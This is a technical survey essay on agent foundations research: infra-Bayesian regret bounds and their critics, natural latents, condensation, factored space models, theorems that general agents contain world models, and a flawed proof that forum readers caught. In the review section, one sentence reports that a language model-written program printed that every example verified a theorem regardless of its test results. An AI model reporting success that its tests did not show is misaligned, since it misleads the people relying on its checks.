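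*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (Gelb, 2025) illustrates this with a coin. The agent assumes that the flips are independent and that every bias is equally likely, so after h heads in n flips it gives the next head a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2). If the coin alternates between heads and tails, this probability settles near 1/2, which is a reasonable approximation. But suppose the coin gives 1 head, then 2 tails, 4 heads, 8 tails, 16 heads and so on. After the 16 heads, the agent has seen 21 heads in 31 flips and gives heads a probability of 22/33, or 2/3. The next 32 flips are all tails, and the agent favours heads for the first 11 of them. It makes the same mistake in each new run, for about twice as long each time.

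A caretaker robot is always in this position, because it can't hold an exact description of its building. One reader of Gelb's post objected that a learner can recognise a process without being able to simulate it. Suppose an unknown function takes a network of points and returns either the size of the largest group in which every two points are connected, or the size of the largest group in which no two are. Both are very slow to calculate for large networks. But a learner who asks about a fully connected network of 50 points gets 50 in the first case and 1 in the second, so one question is enough to identify the function. A defender replied that such cases are rare, and that it is very unlikely anyone could write down a list of hypotheses that a machine can feasibly learn and that includes an exact description of the universe.

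### Replacing a probability with a set of probabilities

Kosoy and Appel's answer is infra-Bayesianism, presented in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020). An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, which lets it limit some of what can happen and leave the rest open. The agent finds each action's lowest expected reward over the set, then takes the action for which this is highest.

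Suppose the robot knows only that the next ball from an urn will be red with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7. It can choose between a bet that pays 1 if the ball is red and a sure payment of 0.4. The worst case for the bet is a probability of 0.3, so the robot values the bet at 0.3 and takes the 0.4. It would also turn down a bet that pays 1 if the ball is not red, because the worst case is then 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. A Bayesian robot with a single probability p for red would not refuse both bets, because it would value them at p and 1 − p, and at least one of those is 0.5 or more.

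The robot can do better by tossing a fair coin to decide which bet to take. Its chance of winning is then 0.5 × p + 0.5 × (1 − p), which is 0.5 whatever p is, so it prefers the coin toss to the sure 0.4. Yet it prefers the sure 0.4 to either bet alone. Together, these preferences violate the independence axiom if we apply the axiom to bets with unknown odds. The coin toss guarantees a 0.5 chance only if nobody can see the coin and then change the urn.

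The robot has a prior over many laws and learns from experience which ones hold. If it learns that opening the vent always cools the lobby, it will rely on this even if it has no idea what else will happen in the building. It assumes the worst only about what those laws don't determine. The theory requires each set of distributions to be convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members. Adding the mixtures doesn't change the worst case, because a mixture is never worse for the agent than the worst distribution in it.

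Gelb shows how using a set of probability distributions can protect an agent from an opponent who can predict it. Omega has two yes-or-no questions and can predict Bob's answers. Bob gives each possible answer a probability of 1/2. Omega picks one question, and Bob may bet on the answer, winning $1.10 if he is right and losing $1 if he is wrong. Bob is a Bayesian who assumes that his bet does not affect the truth, so the bet looks good to him. But he has only a 1/4 chance of being right about both questions, and otherwise Omega asks one he will get wrong. His expected payoff is 1/4 × $1.10 − 3/4 × $1, a loss of about 48 cents. Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, uses a set that covers every way Omega might choose the question. Her worst case is Bob's actual situation, so she refuses to bet and loses nothing.

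A law can also describe an environment that simulates the agent and responds to what the agent would do, as the host of AXRP (2021) notes. The predictor in Newcomb's problem is an example. LessWrong's *Infra-Bayesianism* index lists a formal treatment of such problems that Gelb posted in December 2025.

### Regret

Learning theorists usually judge an agent by its regret, which is how much worse it does than the best policy for the environment it turns out to be in. A regret bound is a proved limit on this shortfall. In the infra-Bayesian version, the comparison is with the best reward that a law guarantees:

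regret = T × (the highest reward per round that the law guarantees) − (the agent's expected total reward over T rounds),

where the environment is the worst one that obeys the law.

In the urn example, the law guarantees 0.4 per round to a robot that always takes the sure payment, or 40 over 100 rounds. If the robot spends 10 of those rounds trying the bet on red, it may earn only 0.3 in each, so its regret is 1. Learning requires some experiments like this. A set of hypotheses is learnable if a patient enough agent's average regret per round can approach zero under every hypothesis in the set.

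Low regret can still guarantee the agent a good reward in a favorable world. Suppose red comes up 70% of the time, and the robot's hypotheses include the law "red has a probability of at least 0.6". This law is true and guarantees 0.6 per round. A robot with low regret under every law on its list must therefore average almost 0.6 or more per round in the long run.

### What the 2025 papers prove

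*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) proves regret bounds for a wide range of such laws. On each round, the agent takes an action, sees an outcome and works out its reward. The environment picks the outcome's probabilities from the set the law allows, and its choice may depend on everything the agent has done so far.

The algorithm keeps an estimate of how the environment behaves and chooses its actions partly at random. It sets the odds so that, for each law on the list, either the agent will lose little if the law is true or the outcome will help to show whether it is true. This is harder than in ordinary learning theory because a law can allow a set of probabilities instead of specifying one. If the robot estimates that red has a probability of 0.4 to 0.6, every probability in that range also fits the law "0.3 to 0.7", so the robot can't use the estimate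 to rule out the wider law. The algorithm forms its estimates by imitating a prediction market, as a logical inductor does.

The paper's upper and lower bounds on regret do not match, but together they determine which lists of laws allow regret to grow no faster than T raised to some power below 1, such as T^0.9. The paper also improves on earlier bounds in two special cases. In one, an agent acts for T episodes of H steps each, in a world with S states and A actions. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the old bound on regret was H² × (S × A × T²)^(1/3), and the new one is H × √(S³ × A × T). If T grows a million-fold, the old bound grows 10,000-fold and the new one 1,000-fold.

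However, the new bound grows faster with the number of states. If H is 10 and A is 2, the two bounds cross at about 20 episodes for a world with 10 states, but at about 200 million for a world with 100. The algorithm is also too slow to be practical, and it is not known whether a fast one can achieve regret proportional to √T.

*Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) studies prediction without rewards or probabilities. A law determines which outcomes are possible. For example, a car at rest may stay still or pull away, depending on the driver, but it can't reach 100 km/h within a second. The learner predicts a set of outcomes, and it makes a mistake if the actual outcome is outside that set (overconfidence) or if the set includes an outcome that the true law forbids (underconfidence).

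Underconfidence can be hard to detect. Suppose one of a building's 1,024 offices has a lamp that is always on, while the lamps in the others may be on or off. Each day the robot visits an office and predicts either "on" or "on or off". If it predicts "on" and the lamp is off, its mistake rules out only that office. If it predicts "on or off" for the special office, that is also a mistake, but the robot can't tell from seeing a lit lamp. In the worst case it makes 1,023 mistakes. In ordinary online learning with 1,024 hypotheses, a learner that predicts what the majority of its remaining hypotheses predict makes at most 10 mistakes, because each mistake rules out at least half of them.

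Kosoy proves that for any list of laws, the best learner's worst-case number of mistakes over N predictions stays below a constant, grows roughly as √N, or grows in proportion to N. The √N case does not occur in ordinary online learning. Like Appel and Kosoy's bounds, the proof still assumes that one of the laws on the list is true. This assumption is much weaker than before, because a law such as "the lamp may be on or off" is true of any lamp. But a list of very weak laws gives very weak guarantees.

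### Learnability as a test of definitions

Kosoy uses theorems of this kind to decide which definitions of a good agent are worth keeping. Byrnes (2021), in *My take on Vanessa Kosoy’s take on AGI safety*, calls this a "desiderata-first" approach. Most safety researchers start with an algorithm that might lead to powerful AI and ask how to make it safe. Kosoy wants to start with precise conditions under which any algorithm would be safe, then find algorithms that provably meet them. A regret bound can serve as one of these conditions, but only if some algorithm can achieve it.

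Some lists of hypotheses fail this test. Suppose that in one environment, pressing a button on the first day makes every later day perfect and not pressing it makes every later day terrible, while in a second environment the effects are reversed. No policy has low regret in both, so no agent can satisfy a definition that requires it to do well in both. A researcher then has to change either the list or the requirement.

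Learning theorists call such an irreversible choice a trap. They usually exclude traps, for example by assuming that the agent can get from any state to any other. This is a serious restriction, because buildings and people can suffer permanent damage. Infra-Bayesianism doesn't try to solve this problem, but Kosoy's separate work on delegative reinforcement learning approaches it by letting the agent hand risky decisions to an adviser.

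### Debts to other disciplines

The two 2025 papers use the standard methods of academic learning theory, and Kosoy is affiliated with the mathematics faculty of the Technion in Israel. Researchers in robust reinforcement learning already let the environment choose from sets of probabilities. They usually train an agent in a simulator and want it to perform well in a slightly different reality, so their sets contain all probabilities within a certain distance of the simulator's. Appel and Kosoy drop this restriction and let the agent learn directly from the world. Their problem is equivalent to a two-player game in which the second player chooses the probabilities, so they can compare one of their bounds with earlier work on games.

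The sets come from the theory of imprecise probability. In AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy says that mostly decision theorists and economists had used it before. For instance, the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave axioms for the worst-case rule in 1989. Specialists call a set of probability distributions a credal set, and nLab's *infra-Bayesianism* describes Kosoy and Appel's most general objects, infradistributions, as a generalisation of credal sets. Kosoy and Appel mainly add a theory of how an agent that reasons this way can learn. Researchers who start from AIXI have also arrived at the same mathematics, as in Wyeth's April 2025 article *I "invented" semimeasure theory and all I got was imprecise probability theory*.

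### Matolcsi's objections

David Matolcsi, the former ARC researcher whose objections to ARC's agenda came up earlier, studied infra-Bayesianism in detail on a research scholarship. In *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* (2023), Matolcsi concludes that infra-Bayesianism improves on classical learning theory, but that the general guarantees anyone can currently prove are "pretty weak".

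We can adapt one of Matolcsi's examples to the caretaker robot. A boiler fault costs £3 a day, and leaving a window open costs £1. The robot's program contains an absurd clause that leaves the window open if faults have so far occurred on exactly every other day, and keeps it shut otherwise. Suppose all the robot's hypotheses are laws of the form "the daily probability of a fault lies between these two numbers". Unless the law allows both 0 and 1, the alternating pattern soon breaks and the clause costs almost nothing. If the law does allow both, the worst case is a fault every day, at £3 a day. Alternating faults would cost an average of only £2.50 a day, including £1 for the window, so an adversary has no reason to produce them. The robot therefore has low regret under every law on its list, even though it would leave the window open forever in a building where faults alternate.

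Adding the law "no faults on even days" solves this case, because the law guarantees a cost of at most £1.50 a day and the robot pays £2.50. The advantage over classical theory is that a rough law is often enough. For example, suppose faults occur on exactly the days whose number isn't divisible by any square above 1. The robot may only need to know the law "no faults on days divisible by 4 or 9". Still, the list will always cover some patterns poorly, and Matolcsi doubts that anyone can describe a list detailed enough for the real world yet small enough to fit in an agent.

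The underlying difficulty is that the guarantee weakens when things go better than the agent's laws can explain. Matolcsi mocks this with an agent that has learned that a hot stove burns its hand. When the rain stops and the agent finds a coin in its pocket, none of its laws can explain the good luck, so nothing in the theory prevents it from touching the stove again.

A defender, apparently Kosoy, replied that an agent that touches the stove is exploring, and that early chemists must also have looked foolish. Matolcsi answered that this agent had finished exploring and already knew about the stove. The defender then conceded that a regret bound alone doesn't rule this out, but argued that a natural algorithm would touch the stove only if some plausible hypothesis favoured it.

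The defender also proposed a stronger condition to try to rule it out, which was that the agent should converge to a policy that remains the best when the true law includes a little random noise. The defender soon withdrew this because two laws can both be true, one more specific than the other, and there may be no single policy that is best for both. The defender tentatively concluded that an agent with a rich enough prior may have to touch the stove occasionally, since it can never be sure that doing so has no hidden benefit.

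Matolcsi considered another repair, a law that limits the agent's average loss from the rest of the world. The learnability test makes this difficult. If the law averages over a fixed period, a long enough run of bad luck will refute it. If it averages over the agent's whole life, it has to depend on how long the agent expects to live, and such laws can be unlearnable. For example, an agent would have to let a stove burn it for half its life to test the hypothesis that the stove will then start turning things to gold.

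Infra-Bayesian physicalism, Kosoy's 2021 extension of the theory to agents that are part of the physical world, faces a different objection. It implies that an agent acts as if no event had negative value, because the agent assumes that every kind of suffering already happens in places it can't observe, and under the theory a second copy of the same experience is no worse than the first. Matolcsi considers this a sign of a deeper flaw, and Kosoy agrees that it conflicts with human preferences. LessWrong's index lists a version without this implication, which Marcus Ogren posted in April 2025.

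The main disagreement is about whether a suitable prior exists. The defender thinks a prior can very likely be both rich and practical to compute with, because deep learning shows that simple algorithms can acquire abilities in many fields. Matolcsi suspects that theorists cannot say much about which lists of laws are realistic. Deep learning is good evidence that some practical learning method works across many fields, but it doesn't show that the method satisfies an infra-Bayesian regret bound.

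## Using information theory, causality and physics: concepts and world models

A regret bound limits how badly an agent can do, but shows little about what the agent has learned or whether people would recognise that knowledge. Suppose the building's owner tells the caretaker robot to keep the boiler at a safe setting. The robot can follow this instruction only if something in its model corresponds to what the owner means by the boiler's setting. Agent foundations researchers have therefore asked when different minds must divide the world into the same concepts, and when a capable agent must contain a model of its world.

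Two minds can agree about every observation and still use different concepts, as the philosopher W. V. O. Quine pointed out about scientific theories in 1975. But children learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must already have a good idea of which concepts a word might refer to. Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is that the world has small summaries, useful for prediction, that many different minds will come to use. Philosophers have long debated a similar idea, natural kinds, which are categories that follow real structure in the world instead of human convention.

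### Two batches of coin flips

Wentworth's candidate for such a summary is the natural latent, which the first section illustrated with two rooms that share a boiler. Let X₁ and X₂ be two observations and Λ a latent variable. Write H(Λ given X₁) for the uncertainty about Λ, in bits, that someone who knows X₁ still has. Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: P(X₁, X₂ given Λ) = P(X₁ given Λ) × P(X₂ given Λ)
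- Redundancy: H(Λ given X₁) = 0 and H(Λ given X₂) = 0

Suppose someone flips a bent coin in two batches of 1,000, and every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start. Given the bias, the two batches are independent, so the bias satisfies mediation exactly. It nearly satisfies redundancy, because either batch alone gives a good estimate of it. If the coin lands heads about half the time, the share of heads in a batch has a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000), or about 0.016.

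One batch gives the bias to the nearest tenth about nine times in ten, but it can't reliably give the third decimal place. Rounding the bias makes redundancy easier to satisfy, but mediation no longer holds because the two batches also share some information about the second decimal place, which rounding removes. An exact natural latent exists only if some feature of X₁ always equals some feature of X₂, and the two observations are independent once that feature is fixed. The coin has no nontrivial feature like this, since any number of heads in the first batch can occur with any number in the second.

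*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) therefore allows for errors, measured in bits. It calculates the error for a cruder summary, which is whether most flips in the first batch are heads. Someone who sees only the second batch has on average 0.058 bits of uncertainty about this, almost all of it from coins with a bias close to 1/2.

### When a translation must exist

Wentworth and Lorell's main theorem is about two agents who make the same predictions but may explain them differently. Suppose the owner and the robot assign the same probabilities to the readings X₁ and X₂ of two thermometers. The owner explains the connection between the readings using the boiler's setting, Λ. The robot uses some other latent variable, M, which might be a list of water pressures in a hundred pipes. Suppose also that both Λ and M satisfy mediation. Then the owner can be sure that Λ is a function of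 M, whatever M is, if and only if Λ is a natural latent.

The exact case has a short proof. If Λ is a natural latent, either reading alone determines it, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. Given any value of M, the two readings are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. But they are always equal, and a quantity can be independent of itself only if it is constant. Λ is therefore constant for each value of M, which means M determines Λ.

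For the other direction, suppose the robot uses the first reading, X₁, as its latent variable. This satisfies mediation, because someone who already knows X₁ learns nothing more about X₂ by looking at X₁ again. So if Λ is a function of every possible M, it must be a function of X₁. By the same argument, it must also be a function of X₂, so Λ satisfies redundancy.

If M falls short of mediation by ε bits and each reading leaves at most δ bits of uncertainty about Λ, then M leaves at most ε + 2δ bits of uncertainty about Λ. In the coin example, the bias satisfies mediation exactly, so ε is 0. Since δ is 0.058, the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about whether most flips in the first batch are heads. The bound gets worse as the number of separate observations grows, so Wentworth and Lorell recommend treating 1,000 rolls of a die as two batches of 500.

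The theorem covers every possible M, including those of minds nobody has built yet. But it assumes that the owner and the robot make the same predictions about the two readings, and an AI that understands the heating much better than its owner may predict them differently. The theorem also guarantees only that a translation exists, so the owner still has to find out which of the robot's internal variables to translate.

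### The 2023 critique

By 2023, Wentworth had worked on natural abstractions for several years, mostly in informal posts. In *Natural Abstractions* (2023), Chan, Lang and Jenner separated the claims in those posts, wrote out formal proofs of two results and listed what was missing. They agreed that the subject mattered but thought the theorems gave little support to the main claims.

One complaint was that the theorems described infinite limits. Wentworth's telephone theorem, for example, concerns a message that passes along an endless chain of variables, each depending only on the one before. In the limit, each piece of information is either perfectly preserved or completely lost. But most useful concepts fall between these extremes. A gear's speed, for instance, matters to someone a few feet away but not to someone in another galaxy. Wentworth accepted this complaint, and the 2025 theorem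 addresses it by giving error bounds for finite systems. The 2025 paper also gives a full proof, whereas some of the earlier claims had only proof sketches.

Another complaint was that the definitions depend on how the theorist divides the world into variables. Suppose the positions of two particles are (11, 9), (9, 11), (−9, −11) or (−11, −9), with equal probability. Either position reveals the other, so the two positions share 2 bits of information. A physicist could equally well describe the pair by its centre, which is 10 or −10, and by which particle is further to the right. These two variables are independent, so they share no information and the natural latent disappears.

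Wentworth replied that physical influence is local, which gives a strongly preferred way to divide the world into patches of space and time. One of the critics doubted this, because physicists often find it reasonable to describe many particles by their centre of mass and their distances from it. The 2025 paper does not solve the problem, since it assumes both agents divide the observations the same way.

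Chan and colleagues also pointed out that information theory doesn't account for how a mind stores its information. If the robot stores the boiler's setting in scrambled form, like the encrypted logs in the second section, the owner can't feasibly use it. Wentworth agreed and was already working on the problem in 2023. The 2025 theorem doesn't solve it, because the theorem's functions can be arbitrarily hard to compute.

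No theorem at the time showed that minds will learn natural abstractions. Wentworth and Lorell now have a partial argument that they will. The translation theorem implies that a natural latent is the smallest summary that satisfies mediation, so using it would help a system that can pass only a little information between its parts. They present this as an intuition and haven't proved it.

Finally, the mathematics defined all the shared information at once and could not separate it into individual concepts. Sam Eisenstat, who has worked at MIRI, developed a theory that separates it.

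### Filing information by what it concerns

The boiler affects every room in the building, but a blocked pipe might affect only the third floor. A natural latent for all the rooms would include the boiler's setting and leave out the pipe. In Eisenstat's theory, called condensation, each latent variable has a list of the observations it concerns.

*Condensation* (Demski, 2025) explains the idea with an information desk. The clerks keep information in notebooks tagged with the questions each one helps to answer. A visitor may ask several questions at once, and the clerk must then fetch every notebook with a matching tag. The aim is to fetch as little text as possible for every combination of questions. Ordinary data compression instead minimises the total amount of text, which can leave it unreadable, so that the clerk has to decompress it before answering any question.

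*Elementary condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) gives a small example. A fair coin picks a topic, animals or tools. Each of the three words that follow is one of two options from that topic, such as "cat" or "dog". Recording the topic takes 1 bit, and recording each word once the topic is known takes 1 more. The table compares three ways to file this information by the number of bits fetched.

| Question | Minimum | Each word stored whole | Topic filed under all three words | Topic filed under words 2 and 3 |
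|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Words 1 and 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Words 2 and 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| All three words | 4 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

Only the filing system with the topic under all three words reaches the minimum for every question. Eisenstat calls this a perfect condensation and proves that any two perfect condensations of the same data agree. For any group of observations, all the notebooks in one system that concern the whole group together determine the corresponding notebooks in the other, and vice versa. An approximate version of the result covers systems that come close to the minimum. The agreement of two exact natural latents is the special case in which a single notebook holds everything the observations share.

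Some data have no perfect condensation. One example is the robot's secret bit, its electricity bit and the earlier radio signal that shows whether they differ. Each of the three carries 1 bit of information, but any two determine the third, so all three together need only 2 bits. Three separate one-bit notebooks are ideal for questions about one item, but a question about all three then requires fetching 3 bits. No other system reaches the minimum for every question either. Demski also finds the rule about fetching every matching notebook somewhat artificial, and notes that the theory ignores how much computing the clerk has to do.

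Kirchner has made a first attempt to calculate these scores for neural networks. In artificial data with seven planted concepts, a sparse autoencoder, which describes a network's internal state using a few of many learned features, got 86% of the way to the score of the true concepts. It did worse on a task in which GPT-2, a small language model, had to keep track of which of 50 words came first. A standard statistical method scored better on this task because each of its features covered about a fifth of the words, while most of the autoencoder's features picked out only one word. The scores therefore depend on whether a method suits the kind of concept in the data. Kirchner did not test Eisenstat's theorem, which would require checking that two different systems with good scores contain the same concepts.

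### Summaries that are functions of details

Both theories describe the information that parts of the world share, but not what causes what. Researchers usually represent causes with a graph that has an arrow from each cause to its effects. A rule called d-separation then determines which variables must be independent. *Factored space models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) shows that this method fails when one variable is an exact function of others, which is often true of a summary and the details it summarizes.

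Suppose a display shows the average temperature of several rooms, with some random error. Given the average, the individual temperatures provide no further information about what the display shows. The average also provides no further information given the individual temperatures, because it can be calculated from them. No causal graph can represent both of these independences through d-separation without also implying that the display is independent of the temperatures and their average, which is false.

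Garrabrant and colleagues start instead with a finite list of independent factors, like separate rolls of dice, that together determine everything in the model. Any function of the factors counts as a variable, whether it is a detail or a summary. A variable's history is the smallest set of factors it depends on, and two variables are structurally independent if their histories don't overlap.

In the radio example, the factors are the secret bit and the electricity bit. The secret's history contains only the first factor, while the radio signal's contains both, so the secret and the signal are not structurally independent. They were statistically independent earlier only because the electricity bit was equally likely to be 0 or 1. If the electricity bit is 1 with probability 0.7, the signal is 1 with probability 0.7 when the secret is 0 and 0.3 when the secret is 1. The main theorem is that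 two variables are structurally independent exactly when they are statistically independent under every choice of probabilities for the factors.

The theorem also covers independence given a third variable. This case is more complicated because new information can connect factors that were separate. For example, two coin flips are independent, but someone who learns that the coins landed the same way can work out either result from the other. Given that information, each coin's history includes both factors.

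This generalises a central theorem about causal graphs and allows temperature and the motion of single molecules to be variables in the same model. It doesn't determine which summaries a mind will use. It also leaves the choice of factors open, because every probability distribution has a trivial model with only one factor. Garrabrant and colleagues see neural network interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks, as a possible application, but they don't develop it in the paper.

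### What the field owes to physics

The idea that a few large-scale variables can summarise an enormous number of small ones comes from physics. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, but an engineer can predict much of its behaviour from its temperature, pressure and volume. In Wentworth and Lorell's favourite example, the temperature of a gas at equilibrium is a natural latent for the molecules in separate regions. Each region alone is enough to estimate the temperature, and given the temperature, the molecules in one region give almost no further information about those in another. Wentworth and Lorell argue for this informally and don't calculate the errors. They argue similarly for any system with a quantity that stays constant while everything else gets scrambled. Researchers have also used a branch of physics called computational mechanics to look for the geometry of beliefs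 inside language models.

Renormalisation is a more elaborate example. In the Ising model, each point of a grid has a tiny magnet that tends to line up with its neighbours. To renormalise the model, a physicist replaces each block of magnets with a single summary variable, then does the same to blocks of those variables, and so on. Near a critical temperature, the grid contains patches of aligned magnets with smaller patches inside them, and the pattern looks similar at every scale.

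Eisenstat (2026), in *Research directions in condensation*, compares these summary variables to latent variables and asks whether two different ways of choosing them must agree. The condition that gives the cleanest agreement requires clear gaps between scales, which the critical Ising model lacks. Eisenstat suggests starting with a simpler case, a quantity that randomly moves up or down by one at each step. One observer might record its value at the middle of the day, then at the middle of each half, and so on, while another divides the day at different points. A few of the first observer's values nearly determine each of the second's, though the records don't match one to one. Eisenstat considers it an open question whether this result is the best possible and how far it extends.

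A physicist who commented on the 2023 critique drew another parallel, with some researchers in quantum mechanics who identify classical variables by looking for information recorded in many separate regions. These researchers also face the problem of choosing variables and, like Wentworth, settle it by appealing to locality. But the commenter noted that the definition of a natural latent doesn't require it to obey laws of its own. Physicists value quantities such as temperature and pressure largely because they do obey such laws, which makes it possible to predict their future values without following the molecules.

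The analogy is weakest at measurement. People had thermometers long before they could explain temperature by the motion of molecules, so any proposed explanation had to match existing readings. No instrument measures how natural the concept of a tree or a goal is. Theorists instead choose concepts that already seem natural and check that a definition fits them. This check can rule out a bad definition, but passing it is much weaker evidence for a definition than successfully predicting a new measurement.

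### From success to a model of the world

An agent's success is easier to measure than the naturalness of its concepts. Several theorems are attempts to use an agent's success to prove something about what it must contain.

In 1970 Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published the good regulator theorem, which people often summarise as "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, explain why it proves much less. Under strong assumptions, Conant and Ashby show that an agent that makes its environment as predictable as possible must follow a fixed rule, with no randomness. They interpret this rule as a model of the environment, but the rule might assign the same action to every state. If a building is so well insulated that the robot can always leave the vent shut, its rule is "leave the vent shut",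 which contains no information about the building.

Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind prove a stronger result. They assume the environment has finitely many states, its probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The last assumption excludes the traps that also cause problems in learning theory. The agent sees the current state, receives a goal and chooses actions without randomness. A goal is a sequence of steps, such as reaching the kitchen and then switching on the dishwasher, or a choice between several sequences. For every goal of up to n steps, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

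A researcher can then work out the probability of every transition in the environment from the agent's choices alone. Suppose a vent sticks and opens on only 80% of attempts, but the researcher doesn't know this figure. The researcher tells the robot to try the vent ten times and to commit at the start to one of two definitions of success, either that the vent opens at most r times or that it opens more than r times.

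With r = 7, the vent opens more than seven times with probability 0.68, so the best choice is "more than 7". With r = 8, it opens at most eight times with probability 0.62, so the best choice is "at most 8". The researcher sees a perfect robot switch between these two values and concludes that the vent opens with probability between about 0.74 and 0.84. More attempts would narrow the range. An imperfect robot may switch slightly early or late, but it cannot often choose the much less likely option without violating the assumption about its success.

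If the true probability of a transition is p, the error in the researcher's estimate is at most

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For p = 0.8, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, this is about 0.06. It is the same for an agent with only a tenth of the best possible success rate (δ = 0.9) if the agent can handle goals of 901 steps. So even an unreliable agent must contain an accurate model if it can handle long enough goals. For rare events, however, the error can be large relative to the probability. If a pipe bursts with probability 0.001, then with n = 101 and δ = 0.1 the error can be almost 0.005, nearly five times the probability. The theorem therefore allows a fairly capable agent to know almost nothing about some rare accidents.

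Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent optimizing only for the next step needn't contain a world model. It has to pick the action most likely to work, but its choices don't reveal how likely any action is to work.

They tested a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. As they trained the agent on more experience, it could handle longer goals, and the average error of the recovered model fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, as the bound suggests. The agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the method still worked because the agent did well on average. Because the environment was so small, the test gives little idea of how many questions a researcher would have to ask an agent working in a real building.

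The theorem requires the agent to see the whole state of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to agents that see only part of the state and to randomness. The recovered model contains transition probabilities but still lacks some causal information. For example, if a lamp and a heater always change together, an agent may achieve all its goals without knowing which one controls the other. In earlier work, Richens and Tom Everitt proved that an agent that can adapt to a wide enough range of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model.

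Richens and colleagues acknowledge that the agent's policy may contain a world model that the agent never uses for planning. The policy contains the model in the sense that someone could extract it by asking enough questions, just as a scrambled record contains the boiler's setting. The theorem also takes the list of states as given, because the researcher needs it to describe the goals. A robot that passes the test for "vent open" and "vent shut" can predict the vent's state in the owner's terms, but may represent the building internally in terms the owner would not recognise.

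## Checking the proofs: peer review, proof software and AI

In academic mathematics, a journal editor sends each paper to specialists, who may spend months checking it. Agent foundations researchers often publish first on a forum, where nobody has to read the proof. A mistake in the theory of natural latents shows how checking can work there.

### An error that looked like a rounding error

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, studied summaries that involve chance. Suppose the caretaker robot summarises two thermometer readings with a variable Λ. The readings need not determine Λ, but once the robot knows either one, the other gives at most a small amount ε of further information about it. The robot then replaces Λ with a new variable, drawn at random using only the first reading, so once it knows the first reading, the second gives no further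 information about the new variable. Wentworth and Lorell offered a proof that once the robot knows the second reading, the first gives at most 9ε of further information about the new variable.

They measured errors with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares a distribution P with an approximation Q by averaging ln(P/Q) over P. To simplify the calculation, they first shrank every error by leaving the summary blank most of the time. They then replaced the divergence with a formula for ordinary geometric distance, which is accurate when P and Q are close.

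In October 2025 Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood, working through the proof for a Dovetail project, found that the first step doesn't justify the second. Suppose P gives a boiler fault a probability of 0.2 and Q gives it 0.002, and we multiply both by a small number z. As z shrinks, the difference between them approaches zero, but P's probability is still 100 times Q's. The true divergence is about 0.72z and the formula gives about 0.32z, so the formula is wrong by more than a factor of two, however small z is.

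Gillen and Harwood also had a counterexample in which the new error was more than ten times the larger of the two original errors. They soon found examples in which this ratio grows without limit, so replacing 9 with a bigger number would not fix the theorem.

Careful readers had missed the mistake. Gillen and Harwood had been confident of every step, so when their program produced a counterexample, one of them spent a full day looking for a bug in the code. Wentworth and Lorell had seen similar counterexamples and blamed rounding. Exact symbolic arithmetic confirmed that the counterexample was real.

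Wentworth and Lorell thanked them and posted updates under the comment as they investigated. At first they weren't sure the flaw was fatal, but they later put the probability that it was fatal to a large part of their theory at more than 80%. About two weeks after the discovery, Lorell acknowledged the error and proved a similar theorem in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2025). The new theorem uses a different measure, which compares both distributions with their average, and shows that each new error is at most five times the sum of the original ones.

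Lorell tested the new bound numerically, and it held. A reader had a language model write programs to search for counterexamples, and the programs found none. That search is weak evidence because the reader had not read the code. The first program printed that all the examples verified the theorem, regardless of its test results.

Lorell was also unsure whether the new proof's measure was the right one for the definition. A commenter defended the old measure because it shows how much worse predictions of the world are when they come from the wrong model, which is the reason to expect minds to prefer some summaries over others.

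Wentworth and Lorell had wanted the original theorem as a step towards proving that whenever a good summary involving chance exists, there is one without chance that is almost as good. Harwood reports partial progress in *Alfred Harwood's Shortform*. If the two readings nearly match, the robot can use a copy of one as its summary, and if they are nearly unrelated, it can use a constant. In the examples that Gillen tested numerically, the best summary without chance had at most about twice the error of the best one with chance, but they had no general proof.

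The translation theorem in the previous section doesn't depend on the faulty result. *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms*, published by a reader, gives a separate proof of the theorem.

### What different venues catch

Forum review worked in this case because two people needed the theorem for their own research. Most posts get less attention. The new Alignment Journal, which covers theoretical alignment work, was founded partly because forums rarely provide deep expert review except for the most popular work. Corrections may also fail to spread. Iliad's 2026 course materials repeated the coherence argument in the form that Thornley had criticised three years earlier, and a commenter, apparently Thornley, pointed this out.

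A contest such as the one ARC launched in May 2026 attracts people who might never read a forum post. It can show that one algorithm estimates a network's output better than another, but a good score doesn't prove that the algorithm will work on other networks.

Conference reviewers have to read the papers assigned to them, but they work quickly and may miss errors. For instance, the 2016 conference paper on reflective oracles passed review with flaws that two of its authors helped correct nine years later. Workshops filter papers less strictly.

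Established journals are slower and usually more thorough, but their editors may not know why an alignment researcher wants a particular theorem. Philosophy journals have reviewed some of the field's decision theory. Even careful review has limits in mathematics. Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, but it had a gap that took him about a year to repair. Referees spent years checking a 1998 proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, and said they were only 99% certain it was correct. Its author then led a project to check the proof by computer, and the project finished in 2014.

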